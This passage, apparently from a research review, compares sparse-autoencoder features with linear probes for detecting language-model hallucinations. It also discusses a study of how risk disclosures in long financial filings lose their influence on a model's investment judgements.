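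| SAPLMA | Full internal state from one layer | 79.1% | 64.3% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 62.8% | 71.9% |

Some of the features matched recognisable errors. One was most active when the model wrongly answered "1993", and another when it gave a year off by four or an amount off by 0.2 billion. These errors resemble the stock figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", that Li and Liu's fine-tuned models inserted into summaries. Li and Liu inferred this pattern from outputs alone, so nobody has checked whether similar features caused it.

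The four features that Chen and colleagues describe are not typical, however. They chose these features because their strongest activity occurred in hallucinated answers, which partly explains the near-perfect match with hallucinations. The score also counts only a feature's direct effect on the logits. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and those after layer 35 could strengthen, cancel or reverse that effect. Removing a feature and checking whether the model then answers correctly would better test whether it causes hallucinations, but Chen and colleagues mention such interventions only as a promising direction.

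These results are relevant to a dispute that began in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. Simple linear probes on the model's full internal state detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes limited to a few sparse features, especially on requests unlike the training examples. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders and argued for trying simpler methods first.

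Kenny Peng and colleagues replied a few months later that sparse features are better suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe can detect only things that researchers already have labelled examples of. On this view, a feature found to promote "1993" is useful even if a probe is better at catching errors. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) applies the same family of autoencoders to research in finance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes a third position in its title. If a few of a model's own neurons are enough to explain a behaviour, researchers may not need to train a substitute for them.

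Sparse features beat the full internal state on both datasets in HalluSAE, which looks like a counterexample to DeepMind's result. But their lead over HaloScope shrank from 8.5 points on familiar questions to 1.5 on new ones, where DeepMind had found sparse features weakest. The comparison was also uneven. HaloScope fed 21,504 numbers per answer into a small neural network trained on only 1,260 examples, which makes it easy to learn accidental patterns. SAPLMA read only one layer, while HalluSAE chose its features from 13. A fair test would give a linear probe the full internal state from the same 13 layers. The paper also reports HalluSAE's accuracy on HaluEval as 82.8% in one place and 85.6% in another.

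Probes have the stronger practical record so far. Wang notes that some companies' safety systems already use them to screen live traffic. But a probe gives only a score, so an analyst who wants to know whether a model read the wrong year would need another method.

### Inside a model reading a long filing

Only one of these studies looked inside a model as it read documents as long as a full 10-K. In it, Miao Liu and Zhizhe Liu found that a risk disclosure stops affecting a model's investment judgement as the surrounding text grows, even though the model can still find the disclosure when asked. They also investigated where its influence was lost. In a 2,000-token document, the disclosure raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect disappeared somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

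Probes showed that the model had represented the risk at the position where it read the disclosure, however long the document was, but standard probes could not recover the disclosure's content at the position where it made its judgement. Little of the information had therefore reached the decision.

The main model could carry the information forward in two ways. Like other language models, it could use attention to look back at the text, but it also kept a compressed running summary of what it had read. Liu and Liu replaced this summary with one from a matching document that lacked the disclosure. This removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's effect, although the model could still attend to the text. The opposite swap created nearly half of the effect in a document with no disclosure. Blocking attention to the disclosure had an effect of similar size, so both routes mattered.

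This is stronger causal evidence than a probe or a difference between averages can provide, and it comes from financial documents. It could also help explain why a summary leaves out the warning about Tarnbrook's restructuring charges, if the model loses information in the same way when selecting what to include. But Liu and Liu studied investment judgements, and a model may use different internal routes when it writes a summary. Many models also lack a separate running state, so the first set of experiments may not apply to them.

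As of early December 2026, no published study appears to trace a wrong figure in a summary of a real filing to its cause inside the model, or to look inside a current frontier model as it misreads a long document. The nearest attempt to trace a financial error is a 2025 case study by Soham Mirajkar, which Wang describes. Mirajkar traced arithmetic errors that GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, made on questions about financial reports.
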